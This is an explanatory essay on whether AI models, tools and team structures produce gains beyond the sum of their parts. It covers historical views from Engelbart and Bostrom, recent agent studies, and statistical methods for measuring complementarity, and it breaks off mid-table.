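# Whether AI reasoning, tools and institutions together achieve more than the sum of their parts

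## The question and where it comes from

A joined system is one or more AI models or people who work with tools, follow lasting rules for dividing and checking the work, and share a store of knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether such a system achieves more than its parts achieve separately in total, and about how large any gain can be. Engineers were asking this question about people and computers in the early 1960s, before there were language models. It has become a practical question because developers now routinely give AI models tools and run them in teams.

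One example comes from the physics of water waves. When several waves meet on deep water, they exchange energy, and the amplitude measures the strength of that exchange. A known algorithm computes the amplitude exactly for any chosen set of wave frequencies, but it returns a number, not a formula. The formula is hard to guess because different polynomials hold in different regions of frequency. The function |x − y| is a simple example of this difficulty because it equals x − y when x is greater than y and y − x when x is less than y. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*, Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026) set AI systems to work, a few days before the answer became public, on finding one formula valid in every region and for any number of waves.

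A language model by itself can only reason about this problem in text. It has no practical way to run the algorithm, so it cannot easily tell a good guess from a bad one. Zhou and colleagues did not test a model by itself. With a code interpreter, a program that runs whatever code the model writes, the same model can propose a formula, compute exact values, see where the formula fails and try again. Zhou and colleagues ran six different setups with an interpreter and no hint about the form of the answer, and none found the full formula. They ran twelve more with a hint, which was sometimes true and sometimes false, and four of those succeeded. Of the 18 runs, 15 found a correct formula for at least one region, but 11 of those 15 stopped before combining the regional formulas and testing the result somewhere new.

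Zhou and colleagues then tried a team of agents. Two "student" agents took different approaches, one deriving formulas and the other testing many regions, and both wrote their formulas, tests and failures into a shared record. A lead agent assigned the work and checked each proposal in regions the students had not used to derive it. The team ran twice without a hint and found the full formula both times. The same arrangement then produced a new formula for a harder version of the problem, and that formula passed 140 exact tests.

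The team succeeded in both of its runs and the single agents in none of their six, which suggests that working as a team helped. If two successes were distributed at random among eight runs, both would go to the team one time in 28. But each single-agent setup had only one try, an operator told one of them to wrap up after 83 minutes, and three agents can do more computation than one. Zhou and colleagues also designed the team after studying how the single agents had failed, so some of its advantage may come from human insight written into its rules.

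### Reasoners, tools, institutions and shared knowledge

The *reasoner* is the part of a joined system that thinks, either one AI model or one person, without outside help. A *tool* is anything the reasoner uses to compute, look up, check or act. An *agent* is an AI model that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions with tools. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between models and agents. In its experiments, the plain language models were given a problem statement and replied with some reasoning and a full rewrite of the code, while the agents could read and change the files themselves. Models read and write text in *tokens*, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and the number of tokens a run uses is a rough measure of its computation.

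Tools can matter a great deal even when the model stays the same. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested three models in six harnesses, giving each pairing 100 programming tasks. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and feeds back the results. The share of tasks a given model solved varied by 28 to 44 percentage points across harnesses. The best harness for one model was not always the best for another, so adding a score for the model to a score for the harness could not have ranked the pairings correctly.

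An *institution*, such as a court or a company, is a lasting set of rules and roles that governs who in a group sees, reports, checks, decides and does what. The requirement that the lead agent test every formula in fresh regions is a very small institution, and it applies whichever model fills that role.

*Shared knowledge* means findings and methods stored where any member can reuse them. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026) offers a sensible way to measure it, counting only results that others can reuse and do not already have, so duplicates add nothing. *AutoScientists* (2026) took all communication and shared files away from six agents that were trying to improve the training of a small language model. Five of them independently found the same first improvement, and the group used roughly a third of its budget on duplicates. The agents that got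 further had followed separate paths, but the group could not combine their findings without shared files.

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents submit solutions to open mathematical problems, download one another's best attempts and discuss them. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size, without overlapping, in eleven-dimensional space. The record was 593. One agent posted a promising arrangement of 594 spheres that still overlapped slightly. Another agent started from it, replaced the scoring function with one that was easier to optimise, and shrank the overlap almost to nothing. The numbers describing the arrangement were then very close to integers, so the agent rounded them to get an exact solution. Agents building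 on that result reached 604. The shared archive let agents continue one another's unfinished work, but this example doesn't show how far a single agent would have got with the same total effort.

### Engelbart's system of person, language, artifacts and methods

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart gave an early and unusually clear statement of the idea that capability belongs to the combination in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the research office of the US Air Force. He observed that people almost never tackle a complex problem with their bare abilities. They use artifacts (physical objects, including those for handling symbols), a language that divides the world into concepts, methods for organising their work, and training in all of these. Together these let people break a large problem into steps small enough for a human mind to take. Engelbart therefore proposed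 studying and improving the trained person together with the artifacts, language and methods.

Engelbart's main example was an imaginary writing machine with a stylus that could copy any passage of earlier text in one sweep. It showed how a new tool that seems like a minor convenience can change what all the other parts of a system are good for. A writer who can easily rearrange a draft can begin by writing down thoughts in any order, sort them later, and keep more complicated lines of thought going at once. That makes it worthwhile to keep special files of notes, which makes still more elaborate procedures practical.

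Engelbart also tested the idea in reverse by tying a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower and more tiring and the letters larger. He then asked what record-keeping, commerce and government would have looked like if no easier writing tool had ever existed.

Engelbart then asked where the intelligence in such a system lies. A computer doing a sophisticated job can be broken down into program statements, machine commands, hardware units, logic circuits and transistors, and no single level contains the intelligence. He concluded that it is distributed through the whole hierarchy and depends on organisation. He borrowed a word for this from biology, *synergism*, which means the cooperative action of separate agencies with a total effect greater than the sum of their effects taken independently. He considered synergism the "most likely candidate" for the source of intelligence. When a person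 works with better artifacts and methods, the amplified intelligence therefore belongs to the system, and the person's native ability doesn't change.

This is a useful way to look at systems, and the spread between harnesses in *Pairing Matters* is roughly what Engelbart would have expected, but the idea is too broad to test. Engelbart found synergism in practically every social, living and physical thing. By that standard any working machine counts as synergism, since loose transistors compute nothing. To make a useful claim about AI systems, one has to state what the parts would have achieved separately and with what resources, and Engelbart left open how to measure that.

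### When a group counts as superintelligent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed the question of groups in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he distinguished three ways a system could far exceed human intelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, with a difference in kind roughly like that between humans and other animals. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects and, by the definition quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023), must far outperform "any current cognitive system" across many broad fields.

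Bostrom sets a high bar, because he compares against the cognitive systems of the early twenty-first century, which include the best human organisations. A large company can do intellectual work far beyond any individual, yet AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense.

Groups tend to beat individuals on cognitive tasks. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys experiments going back to the 1920s and gives several reasons: more people to do the work, specialisation, and members who catch one another's mistakes. But the advantage does not always grow with group size. In a 1952 experiment with puzzles like "twenty questions", groups outperformed individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

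Bostrom expected the three forms to suit different tasks. Collectives excel at problems that members can divide, work on in parallel and verify independently. But any one form could eventually be used to create the others, so all three can ultimately do the same tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, questions the advantage of collectives. It suggests that a single mind of comparable total speed should do at least as well as a group, because it doesn't have to split the problem or communicate between members. The guide considers a group's variety of knowledge and approaches as a possible exception, but notes that one fast mind could also take different approaches at different times.

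A single agent could test its own work from a new angle, but it is less clear that it would. The single agents on the water-wave problem were free to do so, and most of them stopped once they had a formula that worked in the cases they had tried.

### Three views of where the next gains come from

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea of a single vast mind that keeps improving itself. They argue that intelligence has always been social, and they credit earlier leaps to new ways of combining minds: larger primate groups, then language, which let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to reconstruct all of it, then writing, law and bureaucracy. (How much of the human record is due to culture and how much to brains is disputed.) In their example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the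 accounts did for the economy, and in that sense the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe. They expect the next leap to come from organised societies of people and AI agents, and want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents. They give the example of a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them.

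The historical part of this argument is an analogy. For evidence about AI, Evans and colleagues cite their own work on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In that text, models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like an argument among several perspectives that question and correct one another. Strengthening this internal conversation improved accuracy, and training that rewarded only correct answers made it more common. The finding supports the claim that good reasoning has the structure of a discussion. But it also weakens the case for actual groups, since a model that can produce the discussion on its own may gain less from working with others.

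Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, are more guarded. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) they mean a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI (artificial superintelligence) would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, so their yardstick, like Bostrom's, is an institution and not a person. They see four pathways from one to the other:

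- scaling up computing power, models and data
- a shift to new kinds of algorithms
- collectives of many AGI agents that act as a group
- recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI (they distinguish three mechanisms for this)

The pathways can run in parallel and feed into one another. For the collective pathway, Genewein and colleagues imagine fully automated corporations that divide up problems too large for any single member. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the corporation would not need most of the layers of management that human firms do. Human organisations benefit both from working in parallel and from the diversity that comes with specialisation. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues write that it is an open research question whether copies that differ only in their instructions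 can also benefit from diversity. In today's AI collectives, they write, the efficiency gains often come from parallel work.

The contrary view is that the quality of the single reasoner matters most, and that organisation mainly makes up for its weaknesses. *TeamBench* (2026), a test in which software enforces separate roles for the agents in a team, lends this some support. Several models that scored low alone gained between 12 and 20 percentage points in a team. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 35.6% of the tasks alone and 37.8% in a team, and two others that did comparatively well alone scored lower in a team. Some of this pattern could be noise, because a model that has an unlucky solo run will tend to do better on any second measurement, though 20 points would be a large gain to come from this alone. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) found that both organisation and the model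 mattered in a system for automated research. A shared memory made a pair of workers progress faster and reach a higher average score, and the choice of underlying model also significantly affected final performance and cost.

If the contrary view is right, each better model makes institutions for agents less necessary. Evans and colleagues would reply that a better model is also a better member of a group. Each view could be right for different tasks. The water-wave problem could be split into parts, and a program could check every proposal exactly. Bostrom expected collectives to do well on problems of this kind.

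### What depends on the answer

Forecasts of AI usually start from a model's measured ability, which can be too high or too low. Testing a model from *Pairing Matters* only in its worst harness would have underestimated it by at least 28 percentage points, and each model solved 10 to 16 fewer tasks in its best harness than across all six. A safety assessment of the model alone has the same problem, because users may later connect the model to tools, colleagues and an archive that the assessors never tried.

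The opposite mistake is to assume that the combination will achieve more than its parts. A planner who expects a thousand copies of a capable model to perform like a great research institute is assuming that specialisation will help, which Genewein and colleagues regard as unproven, and that the strongest models will gain more from teamwork than the 2.2 points Claude Opus 4.7 gained in *TeamBench*. Such expectations shape funding and policy. Evans and colleagues warn that fear of one all-powerful mind leads to rules against a technology that may never exist, while the rules that mixed societies of people and agents would need go unwritten. If the single reasoner matters most, following that advice would misdirect effort.

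## How to define and measure a gain beyond the sum

A simple inequality captures Engelbart's idea of synergism. Let v(A) be what part A achieves alone, and v(A and B) what the two parts achieve together. The combination is *superadditive* if

v(A and B) > v(A) + v(B).

This test makes sense for two companies that are thinking of merging, since each already earns something by itself. A model and a tool pass it far too easily. A code interpreter solves no problems unless someone writes code for it, and a rulebook solves none unless someone follows it. Each therefore scores zero alone, so the condition becomes v(model and tool) > v(model), and any improvement over the model alone passes.

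Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, 100 questions that require combining facts from several sources. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer. The model scored 0.047 alone and 0.284 with a search tool. That gain is superadditive by a wide margin, but part of it arose because the tool instructions included the command for submitting an answer, which the bare model lacked.

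The same test can be impossible for two reasoners to pass. If two models each solve 60% of a set of tasks, they would have to solve more than 120% of it together.

### Complementarity and substitution

Activities are *complements* if doing more of some raises the return to doing more of the others. Milgrom and Roberts (1994) used this stricter idea in *Complementarities and Systems* to explain why companies outside Japan often failed when they copied single features of Japanese firms. A company that copies one feature without the rest misses most of the benefit.

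For a reasoner and tools, the question is then whether tools add more to a strong reasoner than to a weak one. Let f(r, t) be the score, where r is 0 for the weak reasoner and 1 for the strong one, and t is 0 without tools and 1 with them. Then

interaction = [f(1,1) − f(1,0)] − [f(0,1) − f(0,0)].

The first bracket is what tools add to the strong reasoner, and the second is what they add to the weak one. Tools and reasoning are complements if the interaction is positive and substitutes if it is negative. The relation is symmetric, so if tools add more to a stronger reasoner, then stronger reasoning also adds more when tools are available.

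Rearranging the terms shows how this relates to superadditivity. The interaction is positive exactly when

f(1,1) − f(0,0) > [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + [f(0,1) − f(0,0)],

that is, when the improvement from making both changes exceeds the sum of the improvements from making each change separately. If the starting point is no reasoner at all, f(0,0) and f(0,1) are both zero and the condition turns back into the easy test. So the formula is the same in both cases, and it becomes demanding only when the comparison starts from a weak reasoner instead of an absent one.

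Milgrom and Roberts state the condition for any number of components. A function f is *supermodular* if, for any two configurations x and y,

f(x) − f(x ∧ y) ≤ f(x ∨ y) − f(y),

where x ∧ y takes the lower of the two settings for each component and x ∨ y takes the higher. The components can be simple on-off choices, and f doesn't have to be smooth. A theorem by Donald Topkis, which MIT OpenCourseWare includes in its lecture notes on the subject, makes the condition easier to check: it is enough to look at the components two at a time. But each pair has to pass at every setting of the others. With five on-off components there are ten pairs and eight settings of the remaining three, so 80 comparisons.

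Two complementary changes can also each do harm alone but help when made together. Milgrom and Roberts use this to explain why gradual reforms of a company can stall, since performance may get worse until the last change is made. A developer who adds components to an agent one at a time, and drops each one that lowers the score, can miss a good combination for the same reason.

### The same four numbers on different scales

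Suppose that tools lift a weak model from 10% to 20% of tasks and a strong model from 40% to 60%.

| | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2.25 |
| Strong model | 40% | 60% | 20 | 2.25 |

Tools raise the weak model's success rate from 10% to 20% and the strong model's from 40% to 60%. The interaction is 20 − 10 = +10 percentage points, so tools and reasoning ability look like complements. In log-odds, however, the interaction is zero. Tools raise the odds (successes per failure) from 1/9 to 1/4 for the weak model and from 2/3 to 3/2 for the strong model. Both changes multiply the odds by 2.25, which adds 0.81 to each model's log-odds.

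If we compare ratios of scores, tools and a stronger model look like substitutes, since tools double the weak model's score but raise the strong model's by only half. They look like complements again if we count failures, since tools remove a ninth of the weak model's failures and a third of the strong model's.

Statisticians know this problem from clinical trials that give patients drug A, drug B, both or neither, which have the same four cells. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give the formulas for differences, ratios and odds, and note that having no interaction on one scale implies having one on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* likewise states that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale. It is therefore unsurprising to find that tools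 and models interact on some scale.

Liu's scores are a real example. The search tool raised the small model's score from 0.047 to 0.284 and that of a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.101 to 0.369. The larger model gained slightly more in absolute terms (0.268 against 0.237), but its score rose less than fourfold while the small model's rose sixfold. Someone could cite the absolute gains as evidence of complementarity or the ratios as evidence of substitution.

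Some interactions have the same direction on every scale. Liu also tried a reflection prompt, an instruction to the model to evaluate its own progress after each step. Adding it to the search tool lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 and raised the larger model's from 0.369 to 0.441. Any scale that puts better performance higher would also show a loss for the small model and a gain for the larger one, so reflection and model size are complements here on all such scales. A reversal like this is much stronger evidence than a difference between two gains. The small model's loss held up over ten runs, though Liu ran the larger model only once.

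### Which scale to use

The choice should follow from the decision at hand, and the evaluator should make it before seeing the results.

*Percentage points* suit someone who has a fixed set of tasks and values each solved task equally. On the numbers above, tools for the strong model are worth twice as much to this person as tools for the weak one, regardless of how the odds change. But gains in percentage points depend on the mix of tasks. If a test has many tasks that are slightly too hard for the strong model, even a modest tool will produce a large gain for it but may do little for the weak model, which is still far from solving them.

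*Log-odds* are better for claims about ability. In a common statistical model of tests, the log-odds of solving a task equal the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. If the tasks in the example are equally difficult, tools raise both models' ability by the same amount, and the strong model gains more points only because its success rate started nearer 50%.

*Task length* is the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. It has no upper limit, which makes it useful for forecasts, but comparisons between gains still depend on whether they are measured in minutes or as ratios. Suppose tools extend one model's reach from 10 to 20 minutes and another's from 2 to 4 hours. The second gain is twelve times the first in minutes, but the two are equal as ratios. Forecasters who expect task length to keep doubling will think in ratios,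 while an employer who pays by the hour may care about the hours.

*Cost at a fixed score* is the money, time or number of tokens a system needs to reach a chosen score. It can reveal gains that don't show up in scores. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026), an agent translated theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Once the agent could compile its attempts and read the error messages, adding a search tool barely changed the share of correct translations. The tool did cut the number of compilations by 30%, from 1,496 to 1,050, but the agent made 1,726 searches, so whether the tool saved anything depends on the price of a search. The measure's main weakness is that it can't be used when a system never reaches the chosen score, however much money, time or tokens it uses, as may well be true of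 a weak model.

Since no single scale suits everyone, a paper that claims complementarity should report all four scores so that readers can calculate differences or ratios themselves.

### What to compare a group with

When the parts are several reasoners, the comparison needs a baseline: something that the group has to beat. Each baseline supports a different conclusion.

| Baseline | What beating it shows | What could still explain the gain |
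|---|---|---|
| The average member | The group does better than a member picked at random | One good member did the work |
| The best member | The group does better than its strongest reasoner alone | More labour or computation |
| The same number of agents without contact | Contact helped, beyond the extra attempts | Extra tokens spent on messages, or a poor way of choosing among the separate answers |
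| The same tokens | The organisation uses computation better than one reasoner does | A badly designed single agent |
| The same time | The group gets more done by a deadline | More members working at once |

*Collective intelligence in teams* (2022), a review of research on human groups, calls it *weak synergy* when a group beats its average member and *strong synergy* when it beats its best one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use the stricter standard in *Superminds Test*, defining collective intelligence as group output above that of the best individual acting alone. They posted problems on MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents. The network did worse than single leading models, and most posts received no reply.

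Li and colleagues cite the psychologist Anita Woolley's work for their definition. Her best-known study, *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), instead tested whether groups have a general ability, as individuals seem to. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single factor called g. Woolley and colleagues put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first of two experiments, a single factor, which they named c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores.

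Woolley and colleagues then used c to predict how well each group would play checkers against a computer. The correlation between c and the groups' performance was 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for that of the most intelligent member. Groups also had a higher c when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when members shared the conversation more evenly. These results suggest that how a group works together matters beyond its members' ability. They don't show that any group beat its best member, because the study didn't compare the groups' checkers results with those of members playing alone.

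Later work has made the factor itself less certain, so it would be unwise to build a theory of AI teams on c. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled eight samples and found a correlation of only 0.26 between c and performance on other group tasks. Every attempt by independent researchers to reproduce the factor failed partly or completely, while every attempt involving Woolley succeeded. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably, so the failures are not conclusive. *High-performing teams* (2024) proposes two factors instead of one.

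A fair test of whether contact between group members helps needs a *nominal group*, which is the same number of people working separately. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked people to assign students to rooms, satisfying the students' preferences while obeying rules such as "these two may not be neighbours". They had 196 groups of three work together on each problem, and 234 other people work alone. They then drew sets of three from the people who had worked alone and compared the groups with various members of these sets.

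The groups found better room assignments than a randomly chosen member but slightly worse ones than the best member, so they showed weak but not strong synergy in quality. They were as fast as the fastest member on the most complex problems, but not on simple ones. On complex problems, they also achieved higher quality per minute than the most efficient member, so they showed strong synergy in efficiency there.

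Almaatouq and colleagues chose the "best member" by performance in an earlier round, a method worth copying because a manager would have to choose the same way. Whoever happened to do best on the task itself would be harder to beat, but nobody could choose that person in advance.

When AI agents work separately, their combined score depends heavily on how one chooses among their answers. Suppose three agents each solve 40% of tasks and their errors are independent. At least one of them succeeds on 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% of tasks, and a program that can recognise a correct answer will find it on all of these. If there is no such program and the agents vote, the majority is right on only 35.2% of tasks, assuming that agents who get a task wrong all give the same wrong answer. A team of agents that work together and score 60% does much better than the vote but much worse than separate attempts with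 a checker. In practice, copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, which brings both figures closer to 40%.

Researchers usually test whether an AI team's advantage comes from more than extra computation by giving both sides the same number of tokens, and this often shrinks the advantage. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, instead gives each side the same number of model calls, but warns that this does not equalise tokens, delay, money or engineering effort. A long call can cost many times as much as a short one. Matching on time can also favour a different system than matching on tokens. Three agents working in parallel may finish in a third of the time one agent needs to use the same number of tokens, so a team with no advantage per token can still be the right choice when there is a deadline.

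### Crossing reasoner, tools and institution

A two-by-two table covers two components. Adding an institution as a third requires testing all eight combinations of weak or strong reasoner, with or without tools, and with or without the institution. The table below extends the earlier example with invented scores for an institution that requires a second agent to check every answer.

| | Neither | Tools only | Institution only | Both |
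|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reasoner | 10% | 20% | 12% | 30% |
| Strong reasoner | 40% | 60% | 42% | 64% |

The score rises by 54 points from the weakest system to the strongest. Added alone to the weakest system, the stronger reasoner gains 30 points, tools gain 10 and the institution gains 2, which makes 42. The other 12 points come from combining them. The reasoner and tools have an interaction of +10, as before. Tools and the institution have an interaction of 30 − 20 − 12 + 10 = +8, since a checker who can run code catches more errors. The reasoner and the institution do not interact without tools. These pairwise interactions total 18 points, 6 more than the combination adds, so there is also a *three-way interaction* of −6. Tools and checking support each other less when the reasoner is strong, with an interaction of +8 for the weak reasoner and only +2 for the strong one. Readers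 could not work out this breakdown if a company published only the first and last scores, 10% and 64%.

The cells must differ only in the three components. "No institution" should mean the same number of agents with the same budget, working separately, with a fixed rule for combining their answers. "No tools" should still let the model submit an answer, which Liu's bare model could not do. Every cell should use the same tasks and basic instructions. Han also runs deliberately broken versions of each rule, to check that a gain comes from what the rule does and not from the added structure.

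The interaction is different from what Han calls the *crossover*, which compares a weak model with an institution to a strong model without one. Buyers often care more about the crossover. In the invented table, it is 12 − 40 = −28 points without tools and 30 − 60 = −30 points with them, so the strong model wins easily even though tools and the institution are complements for both models.

Zhang and colleagues ran a real eight-cell experiment, though they crossed three kinds of tool and kept the reasoner, GPT-5.2, the same. The agent translated 400 graduate-level theorems. It could have compiler feedback, a search tool for looking up definitions, and first drafts from a smaller model trained on Lean. These are the percentages of translations that compiled and that two AI judges accepted as faithful:

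| | Without compiler feedback | With compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No other tools | 19.75 | 61.25 |
| Search | 33.00 | 62.00 |
| Drafts | 24.50 | 58.75 |
| Search and drafts | 36.00 | 60.50 |

Search added 12.4 points on average without feedback and 1.2 with it, an interaction of −11.1 points. Search and feedback are clearly substitutes here, and this still holds when the effects are measured in odds. Zhang and colleagues give a plausible reason: the compiler's error messages already contain much of what the agent would look up. Drafts helped a little without feedback and hurt slightly with it.

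Some papers report *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, instead of interactions. A component's Shapley value is its share of the total gain, calculated by averaging what it adds over every order in which the components could be switched on. In Liu's experiment, the value is 0.177 for tool use and −0.029 for planning. These averages help in deciding which components to drop, but they can't show synergy. If two components add nothing separately and 10 points together, each has a value of 5, the same as if each had added 5 points by itself.

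### Errors that fake or hide synergy

*Ceilings and floors.* A model that already solves 95% of tasks can gain at most 5 points from tools, so an easy test makes tools and ability look like substitutes. A very hard test makes them look like complements, because a weak model scores near zero with or without tools. The ceiling may also be well below 100%. Zhang and colleagues gave all the tools to three models that had scored 20% to 28.5% without them, and all three ended between 60% and 66%. The one that started lowest gained most. This could be substitution, or all three models could have reached some other limit. That limit is probably not the theorems themselves, because on 12 of them a specialised system got 11 right and the agent got 8, but 12 is a small sample.

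The conditions in the same experiment had unequal budgets. The model without tools got a single attempt, while the agent with all the tools could take up to 24 steps. Some of the gain from tools may therefore come from having more chances to reason. The comparison between search with and without feedback is less affected, since the agent could work in steps in both cases.

A study with too few tasks can miss a real interaction. The estimate combines the random errors of four scores, so its standard error is twice that of the average effect of tools. With a separate set of 100 tasks in each cell, the +10 points in the first example would have a standard error of about 8.5 and could not be distinguished from chance. Detecting it with 80% probability would take roughly 570 tasks per cell, or fewer if every cell uses the same tasks. Walter and Belo report that clinical trials with this design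 are frequently too small to detect interactions. Most agent benchmarks are no larger, so a result of "no significant interaction" is usually weak evidence that there is none.

When many configurations are tested, the highest score is usually partly luck. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five components, and the search tool alone scored highest, at 0.284, but it averaged only 0.233 over ten runs. If 32 equally good configurations each had an independent standard error of 5 points, which is typical for 100 pass-or-fail tasks, the highest score would on average be about 10 points too high. This weakens Liu's finding that in every setting some smaller set of components matched or beat the full set, because the full set was compared with up to 31 smaller ones. The repeated runs are better evidence. The search tool alone beat the full set in eight of the ten, and the difference remained significant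 without the run that had first suggested it.

Apparent synergy also shrinks over repeated runs. In the first run, adding either reflection or a structured-reasoning prompt to the model with the search tool lowered its score, but adding both nearly restored it, to 0.126 above what the two separate losses would predict. Over ten runs, that surplus fell to 0.045, and the model with all three did no better than with the search tool alone.

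Choosing the configuration on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another keeps lucky picks from inflating the result. Where nobody has done this, a rough calculation can show how large a gap luck would produce. Among six equally good harnesses tested on 100 tasks each, the best and the worst would differ by about 13 points. The gaps of 28 to 44 points in *Pairing Matters* are too large for luck alone to explain.

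## Whether tools add more to a stronger reasoner

Better reasoning can increase or reduce the benefit a model gets from a tool, depending partly on what the tool does. A code interpreter is of little use to a model that can't work out what to compute, but a model that can do the whole task unaided may not need one.

### What a tool does for a language model

*Exact computation.* A language model does arithmetic token by token and can make a mistake at any step. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) describe how a small model solved a competition problem with a code interpreter. The problem concerns a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, where a and b differ, whose corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. The task was to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon can exist. The model reasoned in text that the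 angles at the centre must add up to a full turn, which gave it an equation with one unknown for each pair. It found no way to solve the equation algebraically, so it wrote about 25 lines of code that tested all 10,000 pairs, and the program printed 940.

A search engine or database gives the model facts that were not in its training data. Lin and Xu point out that without the tool, the model could produce the same facts only by guessing, and its chance of guessing correctly falls exponentially with the amount of information in the retrieved passage.

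Unit tests, equation solvers and proof checkers can quickly reject wrong answers, so a model can produce many candidates and keep one that passes. Checking partial answers helps even more. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. If the checker can test only complete solutions, the model needs about a million attempts on average (2²⁰). If it can test each step, the model needs about two tries per step, or 40 in total. Real checkers help less than this, because a valid step may not lead to a solution.

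### One problem from guess to answer

Another of Lin and Xu's examples shows how a model can alternate between guessing and testing. The problem concerns two cubic polynomials with positive coefficients p, q, r and s:

pz³ + 2qz² + 2rz + s and qz³ + 2pz² + 2sz + r.

Each root is a complex number a + bi. The task is to find the largest λ such that, whatever the coefficients, at least one root of one of the polynomials satisfies |b| ≥ λ|a|. This means choosing coefficients that make the largest ratio |b|/|a| among all the roots as small as possible.

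1. The model set all four coefficients to 1. The two polynomials are then identical, and their best ratio is √3, about 1.73. So λ can't be larger than √3.
2. It guessed that smaller coefficients might give a lower ratio, set r and s to 0.1, and ran code to find the roots of the first polynomial. The ratio was 5.8, so the guess was wrong.
3. It went back to 1 for p, q and r and tried s = 4. The roots had almost no real part, which made the ratio practically infinite.
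4. It tried s = 2 and got 4.9.
5. None of its tests had gone below √3, so it stopped looking for a lower value and wrote an algebraic proof that √3 is the minimum.

The answer √3 is correct, but the proof wrongly concludes that every non-real root of such a polynomial has a ratio of at least √3. The polynomial z³ + 3z² + 4z + 2 has the required form (p = 1, q = 1.5, r = 2, s = 2), and two of its roots are −1 ± i, with a ratio of 1. The result holds only because the other polynomial then has roots with a ratio of about 3.9. The model treated a term as positive although *a* can be negative. One more numerical test could have exposed the mistake, but a tool corrects only the errors that a model checks for, and the model never tested this claim.

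### Solutions that text alone cannot reach

Lin and Xu prove two theorems about what a tool makes possible. In the first, solving a problem requires the output of a *random oracle*, a black box that gives each input a random but fixed string of m bits. A model that can query the box gets the string, while the same model without access has to guess it and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For large m, a problem that the model is reasonably likely to solve with the tool is therefore practically impossible without it. The oracle is an idealisation, since a real interpreter runs known algorithms that a model could in principle work through in text.

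The second theorem allows for that possibility and limits the number of tokens. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens to write. Doing the same checks in text takes at least ten million. So for any token budget, there is some problem size at which the program fits but the written-out checks do not.

This argument assumes that only tokens are limited, so it treats a short program that would run for a thousand years as feasible. It also assumes that the input is short or already stored where the program can read it. Lin and Xu's example is solving a thousand linear equations with a single command, but a model that had to type in the million coefficients would lose most of the advantage.

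Both theorems keep the model the same, so they don't establish whether tools add more to a stronger one. The model has to come up with the right program, and a weaker model that couldn't have derived the polygon equation would have had nothing to run, which favours complementarity. But the second theorem compares a program with a written-out version of the same algorithm. A stronger model might find a short proof that makes the long computation unnecessary, in which case reasoning would substitute for the tool.

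Lin and Xu also trained a model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, to use an interpreter, and tested it on 512 hard competition problems. It solved 51.3% on a single attempt, against 35.9% for the text-only model. The text-only model needed about eight attempts per problem to match that, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With 256 attempts, the scores were 82.0% and 68.4%. Only the tool-using model solved 15.4% of the 512 problems, and only the text-only model solved another 1.8%. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the tool-using model was about 9 points ahead at 256 attempts. The text-only scores appear to come from Qwen3-8B without the extra training, so part of the difference may be due to training and not to the tool.

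### The same test with and without tools

Developers often publish a new model's test results in a system card. Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 include scores with and without tools for models of different strength. Chartography, a benchmark from Surge AI, has 100 tasks that involve reading values from unusual charts, such as wind roses and contour maps. The tools let the model crop the image and run code on it in a container. The scores are averages over five runs.

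| | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% | 58.0 | 2.68 |
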